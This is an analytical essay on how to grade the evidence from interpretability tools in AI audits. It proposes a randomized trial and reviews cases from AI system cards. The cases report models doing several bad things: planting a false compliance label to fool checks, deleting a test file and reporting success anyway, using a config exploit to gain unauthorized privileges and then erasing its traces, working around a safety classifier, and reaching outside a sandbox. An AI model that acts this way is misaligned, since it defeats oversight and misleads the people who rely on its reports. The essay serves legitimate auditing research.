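### The trial that would settle it

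Hindsight makes all of these judgements too easy. Anyone who knows that the Oxford study mattered will see good reasons to check it, much as Heuer could see after India's nuclear test which hypothesis the analysts had left out. But an auditor who checked every odd name in thousands of explanations would spend most of the time on invented names. The published accounts also tend to describe the steps that led to findings. Marks and colleagues say they leave out most of the dead ends, and those would show whether grades save time.

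Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. In the reward-model game, the planted documents stated the key facts outright. Three tools that had helped in earlier games with fine-tuned models did not help Karvonen and colleagues predict the effects of prompt edits. Success in these games is therefore weak evidence that a grade would hold for a production model.

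No published trial appears to have randomly assigned some auditors to grade statements and others not to. The closest experiments, by Karvonen and colleagues and in *AuditBench*, gave some agents a tool and withheld it from others. They can show whether a tool helps, but not whether grading its output helps.

A suitable trial would use AI investigators, because researchers can run them hundreds of times from the same starting point. All of them would get the same tools and budget and investigate the same models. Researchers would use several training methods to plant hidden flaws in some of the models and would plant none in the others. The secrets would have to be new, since a recent model may have been trained on text about the Oxford study. The researchers would set the tools' letter grades beforehand, using different models from those in the trial.

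The investigators would form four groups:

| Group | What the investigators receive | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ungraded | The tools' statements alone | The starting point |
| Warned | The statements and a general warning that they may be false | Whether caution is enough |
| Graded | The statements with letters, and instructions for assigning the number | Whether the scheme works |
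| Shuffled | The same, but with the letters randomly reassigned | Whether the letters carry useful information |

Each investigator would name one cause or report that it had found none, and state the probability that its answer was right. Allowing only one answer would expose false accusations that ten guesses can hide. The researchers could score the probabilities with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability, o is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and lower scores are better. An investigator that gives a false cause 95% confidence scores 0.90, while one that gives it 60% scores 0.36.

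The trial would be large but practical. Suppose that ungraded investigators accuse a sound model 30% of the time, and that grading lowers this to 20%. Each group would need about 290 investigations of sound models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Twenty sound models with 16 runs each would provide 320. *AuditBench* ran more investigations than that with every set of tools. Repeated runs on one model tend to produce similar results, so adding models would be better than adding runs.

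Grading would be worth the effort if it reduced false accusations without causing investigators to miss many more planted flaws. If the warned group did equally well, auditors could skip the grading. If the graded group made fewer false accusations but also found fewer flaws, investigators were probably treating a 6 as a reason to stop looking, and the instructions would need to tell them to check such claims instead.

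## How laboratories report these statements and act on them

Anthropic has not waited for a trial like this before quoting verbalizers in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. It has also used their output to find faults in its training data. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a system card that quotes a verbalizer about one of its own models, so Anthropic's cards are the only ones outsiders can use to judge the practice.

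### Verbalizers in Anthropic's system cards

In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" a verbalizer, SAE features and attribution graphs. Anthropic called the verbalizer an activation oracle, although the tool was an early NLA. In the April card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic renamed it an "activation verbalizer" to distinguish it from tools trained to answer questions. A reader who missed the change could easily credit the NLA with the track record of activation oracles.

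The Mythos Preview card contains the most detailed examples. In it, Anthropic warns that the verbalizer can invent details, but treats a recurring concept, especially one that recurs at several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the activations represent it. The grading scheme is stricter, because explanations of neighbouring tokens can share an error. Anthropic is more careful about what a represented concept implies. In one session, the model searched a running program's memory for login tokens it had not received. The NLA's explanations included "attempting to extract secrets from an active Python process's memory". Anthropic concluded that the model had some awareness that this might be unsafe, but found no clear evidence that the model knew it was doing wrong.

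Later cards vary in how firmly they word such findings. In the May card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic used the heading "Preliminary evidence of unverbalized grader awareness" and called the model's reasoning about graders a trend worth watching, with only modest apparent effects on behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing describe the unverbalized cases as ones in which neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In June, Anthropic wrote in its summary for Claude Mythos 5 that its analyses of the model's reckless actions "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". The evidence may have been stronger for this model, but readers cannot tell from that sentence which tools produced it or in how many sessions.

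In the September card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic separates reasoning about graders that the model writes out from reasoning that only its activations suggest. The separation helps because anyone with the transcripts can count the written cases. Another model counted them during training, ignoring prompts that already described the grading, and found such reasoning in most of the long coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November card for the 5.2 models also has a white-box section and a separate one on written reasoning about graders.

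### A false label and an exploit that removed itself

The Mythos Preview card reports that the model added a false label, the unused variable "No_macro_used=True", to a script containing forbidden macros. The NLA's explanations of that line included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" and "possibly to cheat detection". Other explanations described what a grader would probably check, although the model never mentioned grading in its own text.

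Anthropic describes the same evidence more firmly in some places than in others. In the main text, it calls the label "an apparent attempt to fool automated checks". In the caption to the same example, it writes that the explanations "reveal" that the model reasons about fooling a grader. In its plain-language account of NLAs, it writes that they "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection". Anthropic states that it did not test whether any hidden reasoning about a grader affected the output.

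In a related case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The NLA's explanations referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for awareness of graders. Anthropic was inclined to trust the NLA and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned such a feature.

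That may be right, but if a matching feature would have counted as support, its absence should count slightly against the claim. Anthropic could check whether the SAE has the feature by running it on text that openly discusses graders. The system prompt also told the model that most of its reward came from making the tests pass, so an AI that saw only the transcript might have produced similar statements about grading.

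In the other finding, an early version of Mythos Preview lacked permission to edit certain files. It put code into a configuration file, where the code would run with privileges the model was not supposed to have, and called this approach "sneaky". It also made the exploit disable itself after running, and wrote in a code comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. When the model ran the commands that removed the traces, the NLA produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection".

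Anthropic had better evidence here. An SAE feature for strategic manipulation was active during the cleanup, and one for concealed or deceptive actions was active when the model wrote the line that triggered the exploit. Anthropic concedes that the model's own explanation is technically plausible, but presents the case under the heading "Instances of covering up wrongdoing". It reports no experiment that changed the prompt or the activations in this case.

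Under the grading scheme, the claim that the model represented the cleanup as concealment gets an F2, because the SAE features support it. The claim that the model removed the traces to avoid detection gets an F3, because keeping file comparisons clean is still a reasonable alternative explanation. To test this, an auditor could rerun the session after telling the model that nobody will compare the files but that a person will read the configuration. That would weaken the model's reason to remove the exploit for clean comparisons, but not its reason to remove it to avoid detection.

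### What the transcript shows without the tool

Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, draw on their CHIVE results to advise readers of system cards to treat causal claims from these tools as suggestive only. They advise researchers to verify such claims where they can by changing the prompt or the activations. They also recommend separating what is visible in the transcript from what only the tool revealed. Most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool with a reader of the transcript, so how much the tool added is usually unclear.

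For the false label, the transcript shows the lie and suggests that the model meant it for some reader, but only the NLA suggests that this reader was an automatic grader. For the exploit, the transcript shows the unauthorised access, the removal of traces and the word "sneaky", but the evidence that the model wanted to avoid detection comes from the tools.

The tool adds less in another case from the same card. The model accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it. It also widened its confidence interval, writing that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The NLA described this as avoiding suspicion, but a reader could infer that from the model's own words.

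Karvonen and colleagues also warn that a state claim can imply an unstated causal claim. In one of Anthropic's cases, a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model agreed that the block was right, then planned a workaround in which the user would add the flag later. The NLA's explanations included "the task legitimately requires this exact pattern", and Anthropic took them to mean that the model viewed the workaround as legitimate. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, this reading is reassuring only if the model would have respected the block had it viewed the workaround as illegitimate, and Anthropic reports no test of that.

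The explanations also came from the moment when the classifier first blocked the model. SAE features for secrecy and evasion were active while the model was writing the workaround. Anthropic considers these features compatible with its reading, because a model can represent that it is getting around a check without thinking that doing so is wrong. But the features would be at least as likely if the model knew it was evading a legitimate check, so they do not support the reassuring reading over the worrying one.

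Even an accurate state claim may not show whether the state made a behavior more or less likely. In the search for login tokens, a feature for unsafe and risky code was active. The model searched less when Anthropic's researchers strengthened this feature, often because it stopped and refused. It also searched less when they weakened the feature, because it never considered looking in the program's memory. Someone who knew only that the model represented danger could not have predicted both results.

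### Why equally strong statements can justify different actions

An auditor can act on a statement without believing it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a model with a certain flaw does as much damage as losing 1,000 days of an auditor's work. A follow-up test takes five days and catches the flaw half the time, so if the flaw exists, the test saves 500 days on average. The test is worth running if the probability of the flaw is above 5/500, or 1%. Delaying the release is as bad as losing 200 days but prevents all the damage, so it is worthwhile only if the probability is above 200/1,000, or 20%.

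Suppose a verbalizer produces an alarming statement and a reassuring one that are equally strong evidence. The alarming one is four times as likely to come from a model with the flaw as from one without it, and the reverse is true of the reassuring one. The alarming statement concerns a flaw that nobody suspected, while the reassuring one concerns a model that has already tried to get around a safety check.

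| | Alarming statement | Reassuring statement |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the flaw before the statement | 0.5% | 10% |
| Probability after the statement | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| Average saving from the five-day test | 10 days | 14 days |
| Average saving from the 200-day delay | 20 days | 27 days |
| Best action | Run the test | Run the test |

The alarming statement makes the test worthwhile, since without it, at 0.5%, the test would have saved only 2.5 days. The reassuring statement does not make the test unnecessary. An alarming statement justifies the test if it is about twice as likely to come from a flawed model as from a sound one, but a reassuring statement would have to be 11 times as likely to come from a sound model as from a flawed one to justify skipping it. When the letter is F, nobody has measured these ratios, but a ratio of 2 is much easier to believe than one of 11.

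The result depends on the starting probabilities, which can reasonably differ. An alarming phrase can turn up in any transcript, whereas people mostly look for an innocent explanation after a model has done something worrying.

Some responses take so little effort that even very weak evidence of a problem justifies them. In one training task, a bug left Mythos Preview without the tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. This solved the task, but an SAE feature labeled as guilt and shame was active while the model considered doing it. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral. Restoring the missing tool would take almost no effort and would improve the task even if the feature's label is wrong.

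A laboratory can also respond without making any claim about the model's state. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed from transcripts that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. It then audited all its computer-use environments, found that about half encouraged cheating or made it possible, and temporarily removed those environments from future training.

Follow-up work also has to be in proportion to the number of alarms, and reading the transcript is usually the right first test. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos Preview's training flagged a transcript if an SAE feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Each feature would therefore flag about 1% of ordinary transcripts, too many to spend five days on each. Anthropic had a Claude-based system group the flagged transcripts and discard uninteresting groups, such as those in which the model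 was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

Weak reassurance can do the most harm when it is used to support a claim about a whole model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies partly on the company's alignment assessment to argue that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is unlikely. It also lists as a limitation that models may be aware of evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If an assessment counts it as a good sign that an NLA's output mentions no problem, someone needs to measure how often that output omits a real one.

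### A completed record for the false label

Anthropic's cards do not grade individual statements. A record for the false label could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Statement | "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics" |
| Tool and target | An NLA made from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, used on a training transcript; exact versions unpublished |
| Text claim | The script has a label stating that it uses no macros, and the label is false: F1 |
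| State claim | The model represented a checker that the label might mislead: F3 |
| Causal claim | The model wrote the label to mislead that checker: F6, with an E for similar claims about Gemma and Qwen |
| Statements read | Number and selection rule unpublished; seven phrases quoted from one transcript |
| Checks done | Comparison with the transcript; no text-only baseline, changed prompt or intervention reported |
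| Rivals left | A remnant of an earlier plan to avoid macros; a habit of restating instructions in code; a message to the user |
| Action | Find out whether training rewarded the episode; rerun the task with a changed prompt; leave the motive out of the release decision |

The state claim gets a 3. The variable does nothing in the program, which suggests that the model meant it for a reader, but that reader could have been the user. The causal claim gets a 6 because the label fits the rival explanations about as well. The F for the text claim does not matter because anyone can confirm the claim from the transcript.

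A useful test would be to rerun the task after telling the model that an automatic check will examine only the finished file and that nobody will read the script. If the label became much rarer, this would support the claim that the model wrote it for a checker. Removing the ban on macros would be a poor test because the label would probably disappear whichever explanation is correct.

The record also shows that the developer's response depends little on the model's motive. A model that breaks an instruction and labels its work as compliant has misreported what it did, and the developer should correct this whether the model was thinking of a grader, a user or nobody.

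### Training the target against the tool

If a developer responded to an alarming statement by training the model directly until such statements stopped, the tool would become a worse source of evidence. Suppose that, before such training, an NLA reports a plan to deceive in 60% of models that have one and 10% of models that don't. The absence of a report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.90, or 0.44, which is useful evidence against a plan.

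If the developer penalises the target whenever the NLA's output mentions deception, the target can avoid the penalty by losing the plan or by representing it in a form that the NLA does not describe. The penalty does not favour either outcome. If the output then fails to mention deception for 98% of the models that still have a plan and 99% of the others, the ratio is 0.99. The lack of a mention is then almost no evidence that a model has no plan, even though nearly all the readings look clean. The tool's grade should fall to F, because its track record came from models that nobody had trained to prevent such mentions.

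Anthropic states that it never used SAE feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview, although it sometimes fixed training problems that its monitoring had found. Such fixes are much safer than training on the activations directly. For instance, removing faulty translations from the training data makes sense regardless of an NLA's output, and researchers can confirm the result by checking which language the model uses. But a developer who kept adjusting the data and retraining until the problem disappeared from the NLA's output would be selecting models by that output, which has a similar effect to training on it directly.

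As a precaution, a laboratory could keep a separately trained verbalizer out of all training decisions and use it only for the final audit. This would offer limited protection, because the verbalizer would probably start from the same target model and could miss the same disguised representation. A behavioural test that played no part in training would be a more independent check.

### Who can repeat the checks

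An outsider who wanted to repeat Anthropic's reading of the false label would need the transcript, the version of the model that produced it and the NLA trained to read that version. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and NLAs for several open models, so anyone can study the method, but these releases do not let anyone check a statement about Mythos Preview. Even paying customers could not check one, because Anthropic ran these analyses on early versions of the model.

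Outside evaluators test Anthropic's models. In the card for the 5.1 models, Anthropic reports that a partner evaluated the final and a near-final snapshot of Fable 5.1. In one of thousands of trials, the model retrieved files from outside the sandbox, the isolated environment the partner had set up. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that Fable 5 had done the same. For the 5.2 models, Mowshowitz's outline lists testing by UK AISI and a report on capabilities by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Evaluators who can run a model can try a changed prompt, but to repeat a verbalizer's reading they also need the activations and the NLA. No outside evaluator appears to have published a replication of a verbalizer finding from a system card.

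Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information, including model internals. They define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them, so an auditor might have to accept the company's verbalizer readings as reported. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the highest that current practice reaches and the top two as not yet feasible.

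They also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they hold and to lapse when those conditions change. Letter grades should likewise lapse when the target or the verbalizer changes. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the auditors of public companies, which could withdraw accreditation.

An auditor with full access still needs to know whether the interpretability method works. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made their results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results, and gradually turn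 the lessons into guidelines. Early examples of these guidelines include running a method on a random model, testing it on randomly chosen cases instead of favourable ones, and using interventions to check causal claims. Case studies in system cards would often fail to meet the guideline on randomly chosen cases, because researchers choose them for being striking.

They also propose tracking the evidence and assumptions that each claim depends on. If researchers later found that an NLA tended to mention graders in ordinary coding tasks, auditors could find and regrade every statement that relied on it. Such a system might have stopped people from using the known fabricator's report on Iraq. For closed models, however, a public platform could record only what the developer or an evaluator with access chose to publish.
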